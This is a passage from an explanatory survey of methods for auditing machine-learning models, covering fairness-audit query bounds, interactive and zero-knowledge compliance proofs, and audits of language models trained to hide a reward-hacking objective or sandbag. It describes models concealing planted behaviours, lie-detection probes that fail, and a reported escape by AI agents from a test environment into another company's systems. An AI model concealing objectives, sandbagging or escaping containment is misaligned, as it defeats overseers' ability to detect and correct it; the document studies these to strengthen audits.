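If there are two features and the decision flips at 1.5 standard deviations along one and 2 along the other, the boundary lies 1/√(1/1.5² + 1/2²) = 1.2 standard deviations away. If the bank approves the average applicant, it approves 88.5 percent of the group.

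With 60 features, this method takes about 4,000 queries to estimate the gap between two groups to within one point, while random sampling takes 74,000. It is less practical than these counts suggest, because it rules out very distant flips by submitting applicants with a feature more than 2 million standard deviations from average, which a real lending system would presumably reject.

The advantage also disappears for complicated models. In the linear case, Yan and Zhang prove that any method needs on the order of d or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features. At one-point precision, an auditor can't do much better than random sampling once there are about 10,000 features. They prove a similar bound for any class of models with a VC dimension of at least 1,600, meaning that some model in the class, with some population, is hard to audit with fewer queries. Large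 neural networks have VC dimensions far above 10,000, so in the worst case an auditor gains almost nothing from knowing that the bank uses one.

### Auditing through parities

An auditor who doesn't know the class can sometimes use the structure of the model's decisions instead. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) uses the fact that any yes-or-no decision based on yes-or-no facts equals a weighted sum of parities.

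Suppose the bank approves an applicant when at least two of three facts, a, b and c, are true. If 1 stands for "yes" and −1 for "no", the decision is (a + b + c − abc)/2. If each fact is a coin flip, the weight on a, ½, equals the gap in approval rates between people with and without that fact (75 percent against 25). The squared weights on the terms containing a add up to ¼ + ¼ = ½, the chance that changing a alone changes the decision. The auditor can therefore calculate both group fairness and sensitivity to small changes from the same list of weights.

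The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the large weights using queries the auditor chooses. Ajarra and colleagues report that the number of samples needed grows like 1/ε for robustness, the chance that a random change to an application changes the decision, and for individual fairness, the chance that similar applicants get different decisions. For the gap between groups, it grows like 1/ε², ignoring logarithms, and their lower bound has the same dependence on ε. At ε = 0.01, estimating the gap takes tens of thousands of samples, compared with hundreds for the other two properties.

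The method works only if a few parities carry most of the weight. If the decisions on 60 facts look random, the weight is spread over about 10¹⁸ parities, so none of them has a large weight.

### Models that change after the audit

A correct estimate can become wrong if the audited company later changes its model. Volkswagen gamed its emissions tests, and a bank could similarly switch to a less fair model that gives the same answers to every query the auditor made. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate after a switch to any model that gives those same answers.

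Guaranteeing that an estimate stays accurate after the bank changes its decisions can take far more queries. Suppose the bank always refuses one group, and its model could make any combination of decisions about the 10,000 members of the other. Thirty random queries are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 25 percentage points. But the bank can then change its decisions on the other 9,970 people without contradicting any of its answers. To guarantee the same precision after such a change, the auditor has to query at least 5,000 of the 10,000 members.

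When the class of possible models is smaller, the auditor can use earlier answers to choose each query. The best deterministic strategy keeps a list of all models consistent with the answers so far and submits the applicant that minimises the number of further queries in the worst case. It stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. But planning these queries is computationally intractable. No polynomial-time method can approximate the number required to within a factor of 0.3 times the logarithm of the number of models, unless every problem in NP can be solved in time n^O(log log n). OpenAI's 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT is much slower than that. Yan and Zhang also give a practical method that uses somewhat more queries, but it needs an oracle that finds the best-fitting model subject to constraints, and finding that model is itself hard for many classes.

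A bank may also have good reasons to update its model, and requiring the new model to repeat every earlier answer could prevent useful changes. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (January 2026), Ajarra and Basu let the bank announce the class from which it will choose a replacement. A weak audit finds one model in that class with the same gap between groups as the current model, and a strong audit finds all such models.

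They measure the difficulty by the SP dimension, which counts the ways a class can treat two groups differently and never exceeds the VC dimension. The number of labelled decisions a weak audit needs grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε². For linear models with two features, one of them the protected attribute, the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. Using the constants in their upper bound as stated, an audit of two equal-sized groups to a precision of five points requires about 2.5 million decisions. Random sampling can estimate the current model's gap to the same precision with 3,000. The replacement audit is harder because the auditor is choosing among many candidates, some of which will match a small sample by luck.

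Ajarra and Basu also prove that neither kind of audit is possible for classes with infinite VC dimension. An auditor can still measure the gap of the model the bank is using today. In experiments on criminal-risk and student records, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the criminal-risk data and 0.8 points on the student data. They searched only a finite sample of possible replacements, so these results don't test the bounds for infinite classes.

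### Comparing one applicant from each group

The bank may also worry that an auditor who asks enough questions could copy its model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes an audit in which the auditor submits one applicant from each group and the bank reports only the difference between its decisions on them. Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman. If the bank favours the man in 300 pairs, the woman in 200 and neither in 500, the estimated gap is 10 percentage points. How the auditor pairs people doesn't affect this estimate, as long as each group's applicants are representative. The auditor can still work out the individual decisions in the 500 pairs where the bank favours someone, because the bank must have approved that person and refused the other. In the other 500, the auditor learns only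 that both got the same decision.

Their algorithm also learns the rule that produces these comparisons. It draws random combinations of applicants and submits one only if the rules still under consideration disagree about it. Two properties of the class of rules determine how many queries this takes. One is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, which is similar to the VC dimension but applies to answers with more than two possible values. The other is the star number, the size of the largest set of comparisons such that, for each comparison in the set, some fixed baseline rule differs from another rule in the class on that comparison and no other in the set.

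The star number matters because an auditor has to check such rivals one at a time. If the baseline treats the groups alike and each of 1,000 rivals favours men in just one comparison, ruling out one rival doesn't help rule out the others. The auditor can ignore rivals whose comparison comes up too rarely to affect the result at precision ε. The lower bound therefore grows with the star number only up to about 1/ε, and is also at least proportional to the Daniely–Shwartz dimension.

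The upper bound is roughly the Daniely–Shwartz dimension divided by ε, or less if the star number is small. For a class with dimension 20 and ε = 0.01, about 2,400 comparisons, ignoring constants, are enough to estimate the gap to within two points. Random sampling needs about 9,200 applicants from each group for the same precision. The saving again comes from knowing a class that contains the right rule.

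Ajarra and Basu tested the method on the criminal-risk and student data and on German credit records with four groups. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a much smaller error than random sampling. Reconstructing the model could do even better, with essentially no error, when the auditor had a finite list of candidates that included the right one.

When the bank lied, reconstruction was less accurate than a robust version of the new method, which repeats each comparison with similar applicants and takes the most common answer. In one test, an adversary corrupted answers with probability 0.4 whenever that would help hide unfairness. The robust version's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while reconstruction's rose from zero to 0.074. At that corruption rate, the theoretical guarantee requires about 530 repetitions of each of 1,000 comparisons, even if similar applicants always get the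 same honest answer. The guarantee also holds only if the bank lies less than half the time.

The secrecy claim is weaker than the robustness result. Choosing a small set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, but someone trying to copy the model doesn't need the smallest set. Worst-case hardness also doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard for any particular bank.

### One bad branch among a million

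An auditor may want to know where a system misbehaves as well as how often. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied this problem for reinforcement learning in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, and the resulting rule is called a policy. Many policies can earn the same reward yet behave differently in situations that matter to an auditor.

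Suppose a bank trains a system to collect overdue debts. There are 1,000 types of case, all equally common, and in each the system can either send a reminder or threaten the debtor. Both recover the same amount of money, so the reward doesn't favour either. An auditor knows that the system makes threats in exactly one type of case and has to find out which.

Each query reveals what the system does in one type of case. The chance that n queries include the bad type is n/1,000. If they don't, the auditor can guess among the remaining 1,000 − n, which adds another 1/1,000 to the overall chance of success:

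n/1,000 + (1,000 − n)/1,000 × 1/(1,000 − n) = (n + 1)/1,000.

The auditor needs 949 queries to be right 95 percent of the time. Changing their order does not reduce this number, because every answer but one is the same.

The number of queries grows linearly with the number of case types. The problem is called "exponentially hard" because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no facts that determine the type, or equivalently with the number of bits needed to specify which policy the bank is using. With 20 facts, there are about a million types, and the auditor needs about 996,000 queries. Each additional fact doubles that number.

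The theorem is compatible with the guarantee for random sampling. If the system makes threats in one type of case out of a million, an auditor who sees 3,000 clean cases can correctly report that the rate is below one in 1,000. That report would be enough to show compliance with a rule that allows occasional threats, but not with one that forbids them, and it would not help anyone fix the system.

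An audit can be easy even when there are many possible policies. Suppose instead that each of the million policies has its own 20-digit binary number, and that in each of 20 test cases the policy makes a threat if the corresponding digit is 1. Twenty queries then identify the policy. Shihab and colleagues must assume that each query can distinguish only a few policies from the rest, and they give examples where auditing is easy without this assumption.

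The audit gets harder if the system acts at random. Suppose it threatens 10 percent of debtors of ordinary types and 20 percent of debtors of the bad type, if there is one. With 1,000 types, an auditor needs at least 24,000 queries just to decide whether a bad type exists, if the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss must add up to at most one third. The bank could avoid much of this difficulty by penalising the system during training for departing from a trusted reference policy, which leaves far fewer policies for an auditor to tell apart.

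### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Establishing a one-in-a-billion bound takes 3 billion queries, which would cost $3 million at a tenth of a cent each. An auditor who can see inside the model may be able to estimate the probability of a rare event without observing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. Given a language model and a specified way of generating inputs, they estimate how often the model will rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

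One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for having searched. In the bank example, each character of a random reference code has a one in 36 chance of being correct. If the auditor somehow learns which characters push the model towards approval, and draws codes in which each character is correct half the time, one code in 1,024 will have all ten correct. The auditor then needs a few thousand queries instead of several quadrillion. Each correct character is 18 times as common as in random codes, so the auditor counts each success as only 1/18¹⁰ of a success. Multiplying 1/1,024 by 1/18¹⁰ gives the true rate, one in 3.7 × 10¹⁵.

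The difficulty is learning which characters to favour. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input affects the output. Gradients can guide the search if a partly correct code moves the model partway towards approval, but not if the model checks the whole code at once.

The other approach works on the model's internal activity. A method called QLD splits the activity that produces the output into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from another, so 100,000 inputs give 10 billion combinations. Some of these may produce the rare token even if none of the inputs did. If the parts aren't independent, the estimate can be wrong, and QLD gives no bound on the error.

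Wu and Hilton compared these methods on small models with eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. In two sets of results, a guess that ignored the token had average errors of 6.5 and 6.9 on their scale. QLD had errors of 3.8 and 4.9, and the two methods that search for inputs had errors between 2.2 and 3.3. Neither search method beat the other on every kind of input. QLD beat one of them in a few cases, but never both.

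Researchers have continued to work on both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It introduces GA-AMLS, which searches for final-layer activity that would give the chosen token the highest score. AMLS usually stands for adaptive multilevel splitting, an older technique that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, it can reach a one-in-a-billion event through nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of success.

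These methods all produce estimates, whereas the rule of three produces a bound. Researchers can check an estimate of one in a billion by running billions of inputs through a small model. Checking the estimate for the bank's reference code would take quadrillions of inputs, so an auditor would have to trust the method far outside the range where anyone has tested it.

### Trading access against data and computing power

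Companies are often reluctant to give auditors the access these methods need. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation was a six-day visit to OpenAI's offices by three researchers. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

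Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether more data or computing power could make up for limited access. For each of three audits, they trained a small neural network, the probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it received and its number of parameters.

| Audit | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries or transcripts | Probe parameters |
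|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect a false answer from the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three hidden layers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect a lie by a language model | Four models with 24–72 billion parameters | Reply, word probabilities, hidden layers | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 |

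Data and computing power mattered most for estimating the gap between groups. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. Access probably helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

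In the second audit, the developer answers some queries with the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite decision with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With access only to decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

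For lie detection, a model counted as lying if it was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added at most 0.01. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

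These trade-offs varied a lot between models. Using only the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who based access requirements on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The probes also did badly on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. More data often made this worse, presumably because the probe fit the training examples too closely. Scores were no better than guessing, at 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, when the models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure from a user with harmful intentions.

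An auditor can't treat these exchange rates as worst-case guarantees, because the classifiers in the first two audits came from the same random procedure as the ones used to train the probes. For an arbitrary model, random sampling with 50 queries per group guarantees an estimate only to within about 27 points at 95 percent confidence. A probe can do much better on average by learning what typical models in its training set look like, but that knowledge may be misleading for a bank's model built another way.

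Several of the scores are also optimistic, because the published trade-off curves show the best of 64 runs, selected on the test data, and an auditor could not select runs this way. The scores are pessimistic in another respect, since a better method might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues therefore describe them as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

The experiments also do not include a developer who knows how the probe works. Such a developer could choose substitute answers to defeat it, or falsify the hidden layers as well as the output. Even if all 3,000 transcripts in an audit were honest, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of lying in the kind of conversation the auditor sampled.

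## Proofs of compliance supplied by the developer

The bank knows its own model better than any auditor does, and it usually has more computing power. A regulator can therefore require the bank to prove that it follows a rule, so the auditor only has to check the proof. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. For example, the earlier proof that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1 required finding two suitable straight lines, but anyone given the lines can check them in moments.

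Theorists call the bank the prover and the auditor the verifier, and they require a proof system to be complete and sound. Completeness means that if the statement is true and the bank follows the procedure, the auditor almost always accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the auditor almost always rejects, whatever the bank sends. Repetition can make a weak check strong. If a dishonest bank has an even chance of passing a check once, its chance of passing 20 independent checks is about one in a million.

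### Proving absence by answering random questions

Theorists believe that some true claims that a model lacks an unwanted regularity have no short written proof. The developer can sometimes still prove such a claim in a short exchange where the auditor asks random questions that the developer can't predict. One example is the sumcheck protocol (Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, 1992), which *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses to build fairness proofs.

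Suppose a function f equals 1 for each type of applicant the bank's model treats in a forbidden way and 0 for every other type. The model complies if the values of f over all types add up to zero. The bank writes f as a polynomial. This is easy when f is given as a logical formula, because "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p.

Suppose a model uses only two yes-or-no facts, a and b, and breaks the rule only when a = 1 and b = 0. Then f = a(1 − b), and its total over the four possible inputs is 1. A dishonest bank claims that the total is 0.

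1. The auditor asks for the subtotal over b as a formula in a. The true formula is a, which gives 0 + 1 = 1 and exposes the lie. The bank has to send a false formula that adds up to 0, such as 2a − 1.
2. The auditor picks a random number r below p and asks the bank to prove that the subtotal at a = r is 2r − 1. It is really r. The two are equal only if r = 1, so the bank almost certainly has another false claim to defend.
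3. The bank sends a formula in b for f at a = r. It has to be false too, because the true one adds up to r. The auditor picks a random s and computes f(r, s) directly. A false straight line agrees with the true one at no more than one value of s, so the auditor almost always catches the bank.

With 60 facts there are 60 rounds, and the auditor still evaluates f only once. If no fact appears in f to a power above 1,000 and p is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, a dishonest bank succeeds less than once in 10¹⁴ attempts. An honest bank may have to add up f over all 2⁶⁰ types. At a trillion evaluations a second, this takes 13 days, but with 100 facts it would take 40 billion years.

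Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind, a result that *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) cites as evidence of how much a prover can help. Trigger detection is in PSPACE, so a prover with unlimited computing power could even convince an auditor that a network has no trigger. A real bank can't supply that proof unless it can do the search for a trigger.

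### Proving that no better rule exists

A proof can also reduce the amount of data a verifier needs. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) studied a prover who claims that a rule h is nearly as accurate as the best rule in a class H. That is, L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, where L(h) is the error rate of h and L(H) is the lowest error rate in H. The prover and verifier can both draw random examples from the population, and soundness has to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

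The auditor can easily estimate L(h) by testing h on a random sample. If the class contains a rule that is almost never wrong, this test is enough, because a good result shows that h is nearly as good as the best rule. But if h errs on 15 percent of people, it could be excellent for its class or very poor. To tell which, the auditor needs a certificate of absence, which is evidence that no other rule in the class does much better.

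Suppose the bank sets a separate income cutoff in each of 10,000 postcodes and approves everyone at or above it. The bank says that no other set of cutoffs would predict repayment much better. For each postcode, it sends an income X and claims that 3 percent of applicants earn less than X and would repay, and that another 3 percent earn X or more and would default. A cutoff above X refuses everyone in the first group, and a cutoff at or below X approves everyone in the second. Every cutoff is therefore wrong about at least 3 percent of the postcode's applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues call such evidence a certificate of loss.

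The auditor now has 20,000 claimed percentages to check. Estimating each one separately would take far more than 20,000 examples, but the auditor only needs to know whether the whole list is roughly right, and can test this by counting the pairs of people in a random sample who belong to the same group. A sample of 700 includes about 12 such pairs if the people in these groups are spread evenly over all 20,000, and about 24 if they all come from half of the groups. The sample size needed for this test grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of groups.

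For d cutoffs, verification therefore takes about √d examples, while learning the cutoffs takes at least on the order of d. With 10,000 postcodes, that is 100 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The difference comes from the bank's help, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an auditor working alone needs about d examples even to estimate the lowest possible error.

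The bound that the certificate proves is weaker than the true value by a factor of two. In the postcode example, a cutoff at X is wrong about 6 percent of applicants, while the certificate shows only that no cutoff is wrong about fewer than 3 percent. This is acceptable for an accurate model but a problem in a fairness audit. By the identity from the section on subgroups, if a bank approves half of its applicants and every income cutoff mispredicts at least a share ℓ of its decisions, then no group above a cutoff is favoured by more than (½ − ℓ)/2. If the decisions have nothing to do with income, the certificate can show at most ℓ = 0.25, which gives a bound of 0.125. The employer who hired no Black women had the same unfairness value, so a perfectly fair bank could not use this certificate to rule out serious discrimination.

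Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the factor of two for rules that equal a weighted sum of a few parities, if the inputs are uniformly random. The auditor has only random records and asks the bank to answer the queries that the Goldreich–Levin algorithm needs to find the parities. The auditor mixes in test queries whose answers are already in the records. If the bank lies on 5 percent of queries and can't tell which ones are tests, the chance that 100 tests catch no lies is 0.6 percent.

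### When the bank's help saves nothing

For some classes, verification needs about as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class for a population with about d² types of people. Each rule in the class approves exactly half of the types, chosen at random. If everyone in the population would repay, every rule wrongly refuses half of the types, and the best rule is the one that refuses the fewest people. To confirm that a proposed rule is nearly the best, the auditor has to know which types are common. With a million types, a sample much smaller than 1,000 people will probably contain no type twice, so it reveals almost nothing about which types are common. The auditor needs on the order of d examples, and learning takes only slightly more. This holds whatever access the developer has to the data.

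Mutreja et al. (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that verification takes at least about √d examples for a class of VC dimension d, so no such proof can improve much on the reduction from d to √d. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) relates the whole problem to a form of identity testing, which checks whether data come from a stated distribution. The auditor's coincidence count is a test of this type.

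### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

A developer might also shorten a proof by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's algorithm from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained 151 transformers to take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head, which sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and then copied whatever they attended to, so the largest number usually dominated the output.

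Each proof pairs a computation that produces a lower bound on accuracy with a mathematical argument that the bound is always valid. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
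| Use the full account of the mechanism and check two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for quantities that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-step proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every input that contains 50, ends in 30 and has at most one other value, either 10 or 20, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) or (20, 20, 50, 30), it must also be right on (10, 20, 50, 30). The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, such as "larger numbers get more attention", and assume the worst possible values for whatever the approximations leave out. For proofs of equal length, the bound was tighter on networks that the approximation fitted better.

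The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the assumption that errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but a proof that can't show they are independent has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the combined bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem would be worse in deeper networks.

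Scaling compact proofs is still largely an open problem. Gross and colleagues left larger networks, with the other types of layer in language models, to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-ups by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. But it treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a tighter bound.

A guarantee of average accuracy would also be of little use against a trigger. A proof of 95.3 percent accuracy allows errors on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a trigger might need an error on only one input.

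### Hiding the model while proving something about it

A developer, such as a bank, may refuse to show anyone its model's weights. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the bank wants to prove that it can colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. In each round it swaps the three colours at random and seals the colour of every point in an envelope. The auditor picks one link and opens the envelopes at its two ends. Two different random colours reveal nothing about the rest of the colouring. If the bank has no valid colouring, at least one link must fail, and with 100 links the auditor has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. The chance that such a bank passes 1,000 rounds is at most about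 1 in 23,000.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so the bank could translate any statement with a short proof into a colouring problem and prove it this way. Practical systems use faster methods, whose soundness usually assumes that the prover can't break the underlying cryptography. They replace the envelopes with commitments, short strings that bind the bank to its weights without revealing them. A commitment also prevents the switch of models described in the previous section, as long as the bank must show that its later decisions come from the committed model.

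*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets a bank give each applicant a personal certificate. It guarantees that the model's decision stays the same for any values of the applicant's protected attributes, as long as the other features change by no more than a stated distance. To find this distance, the bank fixes the protected attributes at each possible value in turn and searches outward from the applicant, one linear piece of the network at a time, for the nearest point where the decision changes. On German credit records, a proof took about 70 seconds to generate and was 43.5 kilobytes in size, and applicants can check one in seconds. But the networks had only two hidden layers with at most ten units in total, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

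In *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), the bank instead proves that the gap in approval rates between two groups of its actual clients is below a limit. The bank commits to a model and answers clients normally, which takes about 0.23 seconds per client. Each client sends the auditor a sealed record of the question and answer. Later the bank proves in zero knowledge that the gap over all the records is below the limit. The auditor also selects random records, and for each one the bank has to prove that the committed model gave the recorded answer.

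This spot check needs only a small sample. To make the gap look one percentage point smaller, the bank has to falsify at least 0.5 percent of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor checks 3,800 records from each group, the chance of missing every false one is 0.995³⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 190 million. The auditor needs to check the same number of records whether the bank has ten thousand clients or a billion. For a simple logistic regression, the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop.

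In *FairZK*, the bank proves an upper bound on the gap, calculated from the model's weights and public statistics about the two groups. This is much faster because it doesn't require running the model on anyone's data. Zhang and colleagues produced such a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a laptop, and checking it took 16 seconds.

| System | What the bank proves | Model parameters | Time to prove |
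|---|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | Decisions near one applicant don't depend on protected attributes | 130 | About 4 minutes per applicant |
| *OATH* | The gap between two groups of clients is below a limit | 42.5 million | 115 days for a million clients (estimated) |
| *FairZK* | The gap is below a bound computed from the weights | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM | A language model produced a particular output | 13 billion | 15 minutes per output, on graphics processors |

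At zkLLM's speed, proving the 7,600 answers in an *OATH* sample would take 79 days on the same hardware. A large company could divide the work among many machines, but it would be expensive.

### A correct computation and a property that holds in use

*FairZK* shows that a correct proof can establish nothing useful. Its upper bounds on the gap between two approval rates ranged from about 10 to 2,022 for neural networks, although that gap can't exceed 1. For one network trained on the German credit data, the measured gap was 0.087 and the proved bound was 2,022.

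The formula for logistic regression shows why. For a model with one feature of weight w, the bound is 0.25|w|δ + 0.5|w|Δ, where δ is the difference between the groups' averages and Δ is the furthest anyone can be from their group's average. If the two groups are identical, δ and the true gap are both zero, but with w = 1 and Δ = 3 the bound is still 1.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the bound as a score, since it fell as fairness improved among models of the same design. A regulator could use it to compare similar models, but it doesn't certify that any of them is fair.

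A proof can also be about the wrong data. A developer can prove that it ran the promised training procedure, but the training data may have been skewed, or the procedure may have produced a bad model. A proof that a model treated the people in a test set fairly does not show how it treats everyone else. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, already distinguished between test data that only the tester has and data that the model's creator knows in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a proof about audit data extends to later applicants only if the data is fresh and independent of the model, and the developer commits to the model before the auditor reveals the data. The sampling bounds of the previous section then give the margin of error.

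*OATH* comes closest to certifying a property of a model in use, because it measures the gap on the clients the bank actually served. It assumes that clients report their details truthfully and that the bank hasn't invented any clients. The certificate covers past decisions and may not hold for next year's applicants if they differ from past clients.

### Which statements the bank can prove

All of these methods certify that a particular model has a particular property, but someone still has to decide which properties matter. A bank could prove that it approves men and women at nearly the same rate while refusing every self-employed woman over fifty. Better cryptography would not solve this problem, because the proof covers that group only if someone specifies it.

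A regulator can't treat a missing proof as evidence of a violation. Theorists believe that some compliant networks have no short proof of compliance, and a regulator that required one would have to reject any such networks. Zero-knowledge methods don't help with them, because those methods only hide a proof that the developer already has.

A bank that knows about the requirement in advance can build a model whose compliance is easy to prove. If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output. An auditor can confirm that the risk score is monotone by checking the signs of the weights, or the bank can prove in zero knowledge that none of them is negative. This constraint makes the model less flexible and perhaps less accurate.

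## Auditing language models for planted behaviours

Suppose the bank also buys a large language model to answer customers' questions. Nobody can yet prove that such a model has no trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token triggers, and testing them all at a trillion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Verification is already difficult for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and some of the language models in this section have 70 billion.

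The auditor also lacks a formula for what to look for. The bank's rule on approval rates was an inequality, so a computer could check it. A rule against favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions doesn't specify which sequences of tokens break it, so a judge, usually another language model, has to read the answers and decide. Random sampling still gives a valid bound on how often the judge objects, but the judge may miss violations or object to harmless answers.

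Researchers plant a behaviour in a model and test whether an auditor who doesn't know what was planted can find it. This gives a success rate for one method on one set of models. That is much weaker than a proof that a model has no unwanted behaviours, but it is most of the available evidence for models of this size.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring highly in training without doing what the scoring was meant to reward, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that the team limited to black-box access did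 not find it, while a team with the model's weights and training data did.

Two of the game's tools exploit the fact that a model trained to keep a secret has mostly learned to keep it when answering as the assistant. User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In either case, the model may reveal something it would otherwise withhold.

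With only four teams, the game is weak evidence that auditors need deep access, though it is often cited for this. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure can't show how much each matters. A later game also suggests that auditors need deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in 2025 Taylor and colleagues found black-box access insufficient to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

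Auditing games with human players are also hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterwards. In 2025 Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, and had them audit the same reward-hacking model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 14 behaviours, planted in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others appear only with certain subjects or users. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

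The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used only examples of not confessing, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised examples of confessing. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

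The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat, including instructions to the model | 35.5% |
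| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| User messages with a helper | The target writes users' messages in many settings | 53.2% |
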